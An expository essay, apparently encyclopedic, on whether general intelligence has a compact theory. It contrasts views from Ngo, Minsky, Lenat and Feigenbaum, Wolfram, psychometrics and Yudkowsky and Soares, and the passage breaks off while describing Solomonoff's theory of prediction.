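# Whether General Intelligence Has a Compact Theory

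## What a compact theory of intelligence would be

A compact theory is a short set of principles from which one can derive or predict the important properties of some class of things. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation fit on a page, and with them an astronomer can work out the orbit of a newly found comet from a few sightings. Whether general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including tasks the system was not specifically prepared for, has such a theory is an open question in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy. Some researchers expect general intelligence to follow from a few principles of good reasoning. Others expect minds, whether brains or trained computer systems, to be large collections of special solutions that no short theory describes. An intermediate position holds that a simple process produces complicated minds. The dispute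 matters in practice because some research on making powerful AI safe starts from the hope that a general theory of intelligence or agency exists and that people can find it in time.

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, used momentum and evolutionary fitness to frame the question of whether intelligence has a compact theory. A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, p = mv, so a billiard ball's colour and age make no difference to it. Physicists can prove things about momentum, for instance that a collision leaves the total unchanged. Evolutionary fitness, roughly an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, is just as central to biology, yet nobody can write a short equation that gives a finch's fitness in terms of simpler traits. Ngo argued that even a cleverer biologist could not write one, because a finch's fitness depends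 on its whole body, all its genes and everything about its surroundings, and the equation would have to include all of these.

Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum more than fitness "realism about rationality". He saw it behind several ideas popular among people who worry about advanced AI, such as the idea that there is one ideal theory of decision, or that a given body of evidence determines one correct degree of belief. He leaned towards the comparison with fitness, arguing that intelligence looks messy in humans and animals, and also in artificial neural networks, the closest anyone has come to replicating it. He granted that people do well in many domains for which evolution never prepared them, which is some evidence for realism. But he thought the comparison with fitness still held, because an animal can also thrive in an environment new to its species, and that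 makes fitness no easier to formalise.

### An earlier definition

The question is older than Ngo's contrast. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once estimated that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) placed that remark at the high end of a scale they called the "intelligibility of intelligence", which is the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as results in physics do. At the low end, any such algorithm has to be a conglomerate of special-case solutions. The word "efficient" excludes methods that would work only on a computer of unlimited power.

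Salamon and colleagues proposed to estimate how intelligible intelligence is from three bodies of evidence: the evolution of animal intelligence, the cultural inventions that make human communities more capable, and the track record of AI research. For each, they asked how much engineering effort the result had required and how far that effort had relied on simple methods that work across domains. They compared the unintelligible case to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half produces the thousands of numbers in the second half. If intelligence were like that, evolution could raise it only by finding one new trick after another. If intelligence were highly intelligible, evolution might raise it by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of a fixed design.

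The animal evidence fits the intelligible case fairly well. Brain size correlates with measures of intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, whose last common ancestor resembled a flatworm, so it seems to evolve easily from that starting point. Salamon and colleagues cautioned that the first step, the evolution of nervous systems, may have needed a coincidence so rare that it never happens on most planets with life. They also noted that humans are very good at vision and navigation but poor at long mental arithmetic. They inferred that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking, and that a creature can approximate general intelligence by putting many specific abilities to new uses. That inference is consistent with the view that minds are collections of specialized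 solutions.

The evidence from culture and AI was mixed. General inventions such as the scientific method and market economics made whole societies more capable, but so did particular tricks such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. In AI, Bayesian decision networks were an example of a general method, and Google's PageRank algorithm was an example of a particular trick. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence modestly favoured intelligibility, and they called it extremely preliminary.

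The evidence from AI has changed most since 2010. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo observed that neural networks had become steadily more powerful over some 70 years as they used more computing power, with relatively few big changes to the algorithms. This is close to what Salamon and colleagues had looked for in brains as a sign of intelligibility, that more of the same structure brings more ability. But a larger brain or network may carry out a better general method, or it may just have room for more tricks, and telling the two apart requires some idea of what a network contains.

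### Weights, circuits and description length

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its weights, and they determine its behaviour. An input such as an image or a stretch of text enters as a list of numbers, and successive layers of the network multiply those numbers by weights, add them up and apply some simple further operation, until an output comes out at the end. Training sets the weights by means of a learning rule, a procedure that changes them in response to data. The rule is usually a form of gradient descent, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write in one line:

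θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, t counts the training steps, and L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w and should return 6 when the input is 2. It starts with w = 1, so it returns 2. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the rule moves w from 1 to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3, the right answer. Large language models learn by more elaborate versions of this procedure, applied to billions of weights, and no programmer writes down how to do the task.

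A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something about its input, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step of computation. In an image network, for example, a circuit might combine detectors of short straight edges into a detector of curves. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks have no agreed formal definition of either term. According to Simon and colleagues, many of them work on the assumption that activity encodes meaningful variables, that circuits combine those variables, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms a human could follow, at least to some degree.

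A heuristic is a simple rule that gives good answers in a limited range of cases, such as "tomorrow's weather will be like today's". A bag of heuristics combines the outputs of many such rules, with no single algorithm behind them. In the interview with Filan, Ngo used this idea to explain the difference between narrow and general skill. He argued that a system in a narrow domain can memorise heuristics or store the information it needs in its weights, but that memory is not enough when tasks are very varied, stretch over a long time or come with little data. For those tasks, he said, the system needs something that can "get more out of less".

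The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500000)` is 18 characters long and produces a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A million digits that record the tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one binary string in a thousand has a program more than ten binary digits shorter than the string. Much of the phone book also has no program much shorter than its own text.

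A compact theory of a thing has to yield its important properties, and a short description of the thing may not do that. A short program prints the digits of π, for example, yet nobody has proved that all ten digits turn up equally often in the long run. A thing with no short description can also have a compact theory, because its important properties may still be simple. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a litre of air would be extremely long, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature approximately follow a one-line law. A network whose weights have no short description might therefore still have a compact theory, depending on which of its properties one wants to predict.

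### What the theory would be about

People who argue over a theory of intelligence often have different subjects in mind. One is ideal reasoning, meaning what a reasoner with a given set of evidence and goals ought to believe and do. Probability theory is a compact theory of part of this. Bayes' rule, a one-line formula, determines how much a piece of evidence should change a degree of belief. More ambitious proposals, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that would need unlimited computing power, use probability theory to define a complete decision-maker. A second subject is the process of learning, by which a dataset and a learning rule turn random weights into a capable network. A third is the computation that one particular trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs.

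Simon and colleagues argue that a "mechanics" of the learning process is beginning to emerge. They point out that an experimenter in deep learning knows the network's layout, data, loss and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. In their view, the obstacle is the complex way these known parts interact, which is hard to follow. They compare their own subject to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They add a "psychology" that deals with a model's capabilities, personality and goals. This division roughly follows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm that performs it, and what is being computed.

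Success with one of these objects need not bring success with another, as chess shows. The rules of the game, together with the instruction to choose the move with the best outcome against a perfect opponent, define ideal play in a few sentences. Chess has so many possible positions that nobody has computed ideal play for the whole game. Strong players and programs choose moves in other ways, which nobody could work out from the definition of ideal play alone.

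A compact theory of learning would leave a similar gap. The update rule above takes one line, and the code that sets up and trains a large network is short compared with the network it produces. What the network computes depends heavily on its data, which may be a large part of everything people have written. Simon and colleagues accept this limit on their own programme, and expect a mechanics of learning to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They ask the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats given the pixel values of a photograph. Engineers turned to deep learning because nobody can do this, and a theory that explained how networks acquire the function would not in itself give us a readable version of it.

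Conversely, a researcher might fully decode a trained network, find a neat algorithm inside, and still not know why training produced that algorithm rather than another that would have fit the data equally well. So evidence about one trained network, however good, bears only indirectly on whether learning in general has a short theory.

### Compact, exact, useful and known

Compactness is also easy to confuse with other virtues of a theory, and natural selection is a good test case. Leave mating aside and imagine a population of birds, half with beaks 10 millimetres long and half with beaks 12 millimetres long. Each short-beaked bird has one chick, each long-beaked bird has three, and every chick inherits its parent's beak. The average length then rises from 11 to 11.5 millimetres in a generation. An equation due to George Price gives this result for any population and any trait. When offspring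 resemble their parents exactly, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, a bar marks an average, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example the covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the change is 0.5.

The equation is very short and, within its assumptions, exact, but it leaves out nearly everything a naturalist would like to know. It doesn't explain why the long-beaked birds had three chicks. The cause might be the seeds on the island, a drought or a parasite, and finding out takes fieldwork. Nor could anyone have derived the existence of finches from the equation. Natural selection does explain why organisms look designed for reproduction, and it supports some broad predictions, for example that heavy use of antibiotics will favour resistant bacteria. A compact theory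 of intelligence might be similar, sound and illuminating but of little help in predicting what a particular system will do next.

A description can be exact without being compact. A full copy of a network's weights predicts all of the network's outputs without explaining them. Simon and colleagues make the same point with a map as large and detailed as the world, which would be useless. Newton's theory of gravitation is compact but slightly wrong, as the orbit of Mercury shows. A compact theory can also be useless in practice. The general-purpose learning algorithms that Salamon and colleagues mention would fit easily in 100 lines of Python, but nobody can run them because they assume infinite computing power. Much of medicine is useful without having a short theory behind it; doctors know from trials that many drugs work.

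The lack of a compact theory of intelligence today is weaker evidence against one than it may seem. Simon and colleagues recall that working steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. Ngo similarly told Filan that people harnessed energy on a huge scale in the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it, and that information and computation also became exact ideas only with time, so intelligence might follow. The weakness of such arguments is that they pick out successes. A commenter on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about mathematical research on how idealised agents reason and decide, objected that computation may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalised. Many other intuitive notions have never been formalised neatly, and a list of successes doesn't show how many there are.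 Intelligence could belong to either group, and the history of science alone will not show which.

### Ngo's change of view

Natural selection also shows a gap in the contrast Ngo drew in 2018. No simple formula gives the fitness of a particular finch, but fitness is a term in a simple theory that biologists could hardly do without. One could therefore accept that intelligence is like fitness and still expect a theory of it that resembles the theory of evolution. By 2020 Ngo had restated his doubt in response to such objections. He separated the question of how lawlike the best description of working intelligence will be from the question of whether intelligence stays well defined in the limit, as "perfect rationality". He was mainly sceptical about the second. He wrote that the concept of fitness is sound but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and that perfect rationality might be the same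 kind of empty extrapolation.

Ngo later wrote in a comment beneath Altair's essay that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years. He now endorsed "something very close to" the view he had criticised, though he would have to reread his old argument to say exactly how close. He explained briefly that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He described the field he had in mind as the study of intelligent agency, with game theory as a central example. When a reader asked for a fuller account, he offered only a link to the closest thing he had.

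After leaving OpenAI, Richard Ngo began work on what he calls a scale-free theory of agency, one that would hold equally for the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country. He sees so many similarities between these levels that he strongly expects the theory to apply to them all. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he infers that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment, and vice versa. He has not gone back to the standard theory of the rational agent, which gives each agent fixed probabilities and a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome. He objects that it treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, although agents frame both in the same concepts, and that it fits poorly with agents that act on heuristics learned by trial and error.

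His current view concerns agents and how they combine, so it is closest to a theory of ideal reasoning. Similarities between a mind and a company are a fair reason to look for principles common to both. They are much weaker evidence about the mechanism inside a trained network, which could still have the messiness that first made him a sceptic even if he is right about agency.

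## The view that intelligence is a collection of special solutions

Ngo's early doubts belong to an old line of thought in AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is made up of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another closes the hand around it and another moves the arm. An agent called Builder does little more than switch the others on and off. Minsky wrote that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent, and that the power of intelligence comes from the great diversity of its parts.

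### Knowledge and heuristics

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum came to a similar view by writing programs. In the 1960s Feigenbaum had helped to build Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), showed how Dendral narrowed down the possible structures of one molecule, C20H43N, as its programmers gave it more knowledge:

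| Knowledge added | Possible structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

The first principles of chemistry removed only about a sixth of the structures left at that stage. The specific rules for NMR data removed all but one of the rest. The comparison slightly favors the NMR rules, because they also used a new measurement of the molecule. Still, Lenat and Feigenbaum saw the same pattern in many other programs of the time, which gave expert advice on medicine, engineering or geology. These programs reasoned in simple ways, and their skill came from 50 to 1,000 if-then rules that human experts had supplied. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded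 that a program does a hard task well mainly because it has specific knowledge of that task.

These programs failed badly outside their own subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a rusty car and concludes that it has measles. A person avoids such mistakes by using more general knowledge or an analogy with a distant subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed to write down common sense, which they estimated would take under a million entries, about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Lenat had already begun this work in 1984 with a project called Cyc. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and used some 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Some researchers still want such a resource. *A Community-driven vision for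 a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a long-standing goal that people still pursue.

The failure of Cyc does not refute the whole position. Lenat and Feigenbaum made fun of the hope for a "Maxwell's Equations of Thought", and in the same passage they dismissed the hopes that a learning program could start from scratch and that a neural network only had to be big enough. Large language models start from random weights and owe much of their ability to size, so those last two dismissals now look weak. These models also learn an enormous amount of specific knowledge from text. Their success is evidence against the claim that people must write the knowledge down by hand, but it is consistent with the claim that a capable system needs a great deal of it.

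The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applied a similar idea to human judgement. He holds that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of fast heuristics, each suited to certain situations. A fielder running to catch a high ball reaches the landing spot by watching the ball and adjusting his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, without calculating the ball's path. Heuristics can also work better than fuller knowledge. When Gigerenzer and a colleague asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants, German students did better than American ones. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they guessed that it was larger. This heuristic works only where better-known cities tend to be larger, and Gigerenzer judges every heuristic by how well it fits the setting in which people use it.

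The toolbox view does not explain how a mind picks the right tool for a new problem. If some general method does the picking, that method may be the part of intelligence most in need of a theory. Lenat and Feigenbaum conjectured instead that knowing when to use which method is itself more knowledge, and that intelligent behaviour does not require a sophisticated, undiscovered control system.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in blog posts against the idea that AI will come from one key insight. He compared a mind to a city. Some cities are much more productive than others, but nobody expects to discover a theory of good cities that would let one town suddenly outgrow all the rest. Cities improve through countless changes to roads, schools, firms and laws. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is likewise a name for many abilities that improve piece by piece, and he has used this to argue that a sudden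 takeover by a single AI system is unlikely.

### The argument and its premises

These writers share the argument that an animal or a machine faces very varied problems, and that to deal with them all it needs something inside it that matches this variety. Evolution and gradient descent keep whatever works, whether or not it is tidy, so a capable mind is likely to be a large collection of special solutions, with no short theory to describe it.

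A few causes can produce great variety. Michael Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, recalls that in the sixteenth century the planets, comets and stars seemed to need separate explanations, and that Newton later explained all their motions with one law. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves think analogies between distant subjects work because many things in the world have similar causes, and that analogies would be less useful if there were a vast number of kinds of cause. Other parts of the world look less orderly. One of their examples is "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." If the second sentence is "She smashed it", the word "it" refers to the window. Grammar does not settle what "it" means, so the reader has to know something about dogs, windows and people.

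It is less clear that competence requires a matching variety inside the system. A table of the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries, but the method of long multiplication fits on a card and also works for longer numbers. A short method can therefore handle endless cases if they share a structure. However, short methods can be too slow to use, as with perfect play in chess. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw a trade-off between knowing an answer and searching for it, and thought that knowledge was much more efficient for most real tasks. Their argument weakens as time and computation become more plentiful. Some mathematical arguments also suggest that generality has drawbacks, among them the no-free-lunch theorems and Shane Legg's theorem about the complexity of general predictors.

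Evolution and gradient descent generally keep whatever works, but a separate tool for each task may not work best. Animals meet situations their ancestors never met, and networks have to do well on data they have not seen, so a mechanism that serves many tasks has an advantage. The genome also has little room for a detailed list of tools. Nielsen estimates that describing the connections in a human brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits. The human genome holds about 6 billion, so genes can specify only a broad plan and how it develops. A plan of that size could still contain a great many special devices. Nielsen guesses that the genetic differences that matter most for human thought hold as much information as 30 copies of the King James Bible, which is far from a compact theory.

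Minsky defended his view by pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which serve different mental activities. Nielsen adds that some complex behaviours, such as music, dance and the use of pronouns, appear in all human cultures, which suggests that specialised machinery for them is innate. But Nielsen also argues that different regions may still develop from common principles, and he cites an experiment that Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported in 2000. They rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region then developed cells that responded to visual direction, arranged in a map like the one in the visual region but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. The experiment shows that two sensory regions learn in partly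 similar ways, but it gives little information about language or planning, and its tests of the ferrets' vision were crude.

The last step, that nothing forces the result into a tidy form, is the hardest to assess, because something can look untidy until someone finds the right way to describe it. Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrated this step with an old conjecture about solids with flat faces, that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians then found exceptions, such as a square picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and had to adopt longer and less elegant versions of the conjecture. But they eventually showed that for shapes like these the total is 2 minus twice the number of holes through the solid, which correctly gives 0 for the picture frame. This weakens the example, because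 the exceptions fit a rule that nobody had yet found. There may be no such rule for the contents of a mind, but a failure to see one is only modest evidence that none exists.

### Wolfram's irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the mathematical software Mathematica, agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). But he goes further than Lenat or Minsky. Each of Lenat's rules is a sentence that a person can read, and each of Minsky's agents does something simple. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training puts together pieces of computation that have no readable explanation even one at a time.

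Wolfram's argument depends on computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out all the steps. A lamp that switches on or off every second is reducible, because a million is even and so the lamp will be back in its starting state after a million seconds. Wolfram's best-known example of an apparently irreducible computation is a row of black and white cells with a rule for making the next row beneath it. If the cell directly above a new cell or the one to its upper right is black, the new cell gets the opposite colour to its upper-left neighbour. Otherwise it gets the same colour as that neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no known pattern. No one knows a shortcut for finding its millionth colour, though no one has proved that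 none exists.

To study learning, Wolfram built a grid in which every cell follows one of two rules of this kind. A pattern grows from a single black cell and eventually dies out, and the goal was for it to last exactly 50 steps. A program changed the rule at one randomly chosen cell at a time, kept any change that did not make things worse, and reached the goal easily. Different runs found different arrangements, most of them complicated, with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. The search normally missed a simple solution that a person can construct, which is to put the second rule in a single well-chosen cell. Wolfram got similar results when he trained such grids to compute a mathematical function, using about 50,000 trial changes.

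Wolfram compares training a neural network to building a wall from whatever stones are lying about. A mason who makes bricks can explain the pattern of the wall, but the pattern of a wall built from found stones depends mostly on which stones were there. Wolfram thinks a trained network likewise works because training happened to find a computation that fits the task, so although one can follow its steps, there will be no general account of why it works. He expects this to rule out a traditional mathematical science of machine learning, and probably of the brain as well.

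The grid experiment directly supports the claim that a blind search keeps what works even when something tidier exists, but it is weak evidence about large networks. Wolfram's systems are tiny, most of them learn by random changes instead of gradient descent, and a task such as lasting 50 steps doesn't reward a method for also working elsewhere. A language model has to continue sentences it has never seen, which may favour methods that a person could describe. Wolfram also infers irreducibility from how complicated the grids look, but a computation can look complicated and still have a shortcut.

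Wolfram allows for one exception. An irreducible system always contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, features that one can predict without following every step. The pressure of a gas is one, and large networks likewise show smooth, regular curves during training. Wolfram doubts that these regularities will reveal much about how a network processes information. Simon and colleagues, who hope for a mechanics of learning, could accept nearly all of his picture and still study those curves. The remaining dispute is whether the predictable features include the ones people care about, such as what a network can do and whether it is safe.

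### Whether there is a single scale of intelligence

Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, that there may be no single thing called intelligence for a theory to explain. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two positions. Realists believe that one universal process makes up intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking a bird against an elephant or a chatbot is meaningless. Many researchers fall between the two. For example, someone might believe in a universal process but still test each ability separately because nobody has a good universal test.

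The desert ant is one of the pluralists' main examples. An ant searching for food on featureless ground keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled. If it has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can return in a straight line of 50 metres without retracing its path. In a forest, where obstacles block the way and landmarks are plentiful, the same method would do badly. Pluralists conclude that the best method of navigation depends on the environment. Realists reply that the ant and an animal in the forest are solving the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, and that only the solutions differ. Pluralists answer that "finding a route" is a description that human observers impose, that the ant has no such problem, and that different animals in different places solve different problems.

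The pluralist answer is not convincing in the case of the ant. Oldenburg and colleagues rely on describing ants as merely following chemical gradients, which contradicts their earlier account of an ant that keeps track of distance and direction. Adding up the stages of a journey to find the way home is navigation in any ordinary sense, and the algorithm for it is short. So even if pluralists are right that no single theory covers all minds, a particular ability may have a compact theory. Conversely, two animals could face the same problem, as realists say, and solve it with machinery so messy that no short theory describes either of them.

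Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues admit. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest comparing systems in other ways, for instance by how dangerous they are to others or how efficiently they reach their goals. Both comparisons are useful, but the second is close to what many realists mean by intelligence.

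Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that nobody can measure this with a single number without making arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in navigation, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second is ahead, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts for four-fifths of the total, the first is ahead, 78 to 62. A full comparison would include many more abilities, and there is no neutral way to list or weight them.

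Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human minds seem general to us partly because we judge by the tasks that humans do well. They call AI a "strange" intelligence, meaning one with an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. A very accurate image classifier may still give an absurd answer when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Critics take such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers make some of these errors by responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. People make absurd errors too, such as when they see optical illusions. Neither a single bizarre failure nor a high score on an IQ test is therefore enough to establish whether a system has general ability.

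An uneven mixture of abilities is compatible with a compact theory of how they arise. If a short theory of learning explained why a network does well where its data are plentiful and badly where they are scarce, it would predict the unevenness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale also depends on an empirical condition, since they say that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. If systems that were good at one thing were nearly always good at the rest, changing how much each ability counted toward the score would hardly change the systems' ranking.

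### Why scores rise together

Among people, scores on different mental tests are at least moderately correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same with tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial puzzles and memory. Spearman proposed that one general factor, now called *g*, underlies all the scores. In practice, *g* is a single number for each person, calculated to account for as much as possible of the overlap between tests. On a varied set of tests, it typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists consider *g* a real mental capacity, while pluralists consider it a convenient statistical summary.

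AI systems show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the scores of many models on many benchmarks and found that one dimension of general capability accounted for much of the variation. The next most important dimension separated models that were relatively good at long computer tasks from models that were relatively good at vision and mathematics. The general dimension is a problem for the view that each ability is a separate achievement, because if abilities were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect progress on one benchmark to go with progress on the others.

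The AI result is weaker evidence than it looks because the models differ so much in size, training data and date. Newer models are mostly larger and trained on more data. Sales of cars and refrigerators rise together as a country grows richer, though no common mechanism connects the two machines. Similarly, a larger network with more data might just acquire more heuristics for every benchmark at once. Pluralists add, as Oldenburg and colleagues report, that a large body of text contains regularities useful for many kinds of question, so broad competence need not come from a general ability to reason.

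The general factor in people has a similar alternative explanation. More than a century ago, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind consists of many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a large sample of them. If two tests each use 100 equally important elements and share 50, their scores will correlate at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A mind made only of separate parts would therefore produce a general factor, provided that the tests use many of the same parts. This explanation fits Minsky's picture better than one of separate experts that share nothing.

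Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that a general factor can arise even if the abilities start with nothing in common. They borrowed a model from ecology, in which species in a lake help one another to grow. In their version the species are mental abilities. A child with a larger vocabulary understands explanations of arithmetic better, for example, and practice at reasoning may help with learning new words. They call this mutualism and write the growth of each ability as

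dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, given a person's genes and surroundings. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Without the last term, each ability would grow quickly at first and level off at Kᵢ. The last term raises that final level to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

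If two abilities help each other with M = 0.2 and both have a limit of 10, each levels off at 12.5. If another person has a limit of 14 for the first ability and still 10 for the second, the first levels off at about 16.7 and the second at about 13.3. The second ability is higher than before even though its own limit has not changed. If the two limits vary by the same amount across a population and are uncorrelated, the correlation between the final abilities is 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38. A psychologist who saw only the test scores would find a general factor in them, even though there would be no general ability or common cause behind it.

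Mutualism and a single common cause can predict the same correlations between abilities, so we can't use the correlations alone to tell which is right. Experiments can help, because under mutualism an improvement in one ability should gradually raise the others. Trials of brain-training games have mostly found that practice improves the trained task and does little for anything else. This is evidence against strong links between abilities in adults, though weak links could still add up over a whole childhood.

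Either explanation can account for a general factor, so the factor is poor evidence for a single mechanism of intelligence. Both explanations still allow for a compact theory. The mutualism model, for example, is a short theory of a mind with many separate parts. It predicts that the abilities will rise together, and by roughly how much, without describing how a child does arithmetic or understands a sentence.

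## The view that intelligence follows from a few principles of reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a few principles underlie the variety of things a mind can do. Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has spent much of its history looking for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against building AI much smarter than people. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2025), an essay in the book's online supplement, gives four reasons to believe that people can understand intelligence.

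Proponents of this view begin by pointing out that scientists have often declared something beyond explanation and turned out to be wrong. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" in living things, beyond the ordinary forces of physics and chemistry. Later biologists explained life without one. This history is a good reason to think that intelligence has an explanation, but little reason to expect a short one. The chemistry of a living cell fills thick textbooks, and nobody can work it out from a few principles.

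Yudkowsky and Soares's next reason is that intelligence shows regularities. Bees have brains specialised for hives and cannot build dams. Humans, with more or less the same genes throughout, went from chipping stone handaxes to farming, guns and nuclear reactors, without first needing a special brain region for reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that some pattern runs through all these tasks and that the genes were able to exploit it repeatedly. This history is strong evidence against a mind with a separate tool for every task. But it also fits Salamon and colleagues' alternative, that a creature can put many specific abilities to new uses. Someone who designs a reactor uses language, counting, drawing, a sense of space and a great deal of knowledge from other people. The argument shows that tasks share machinery, but that machinery could have one part or several hundred.

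Yudkowsky and Soares also point to regularities in human thought that science has yet to explain. Some patients with amnesia tell the same joke many times, word for word. The same calculation must be running in the patient's brain each time, and a good enough science should be able to describe it. A mother can also predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, without simulating neurons, so human thought has structure at a higher level than neurons. However, a bag of heuristics or a printed table of answers would also repeat itself in the same circumstances. A theory of intelligence needs this kind of regularity, but the regularity does not guarantee that the theory will be short.

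The main reason people hold this view is that researchers have already made progress in finding such principles. Most people agree that a simpler hypothesis is better, other things being equal, but "my neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Computer scientists solved this problem by measuring a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the program needed to express it. The witch hypothesis is short in English only because the listener already knows what a person is, and a program would have to spell that out. In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. If a lawn is wet on 90 per cent of mornings after rain and on 30 per cent of other mornings, a wet lawn triples the odds that it rained. A witch could have caused anything, so the witch hypothesis gives no particular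 event a high probability, and evidence rarely supports it.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined these two ideas in a general theory of prediction. His method starts with every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra binary digit in the program. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. This is a compact theory of learning from evidence, at least for a reasoner with unlimited time.

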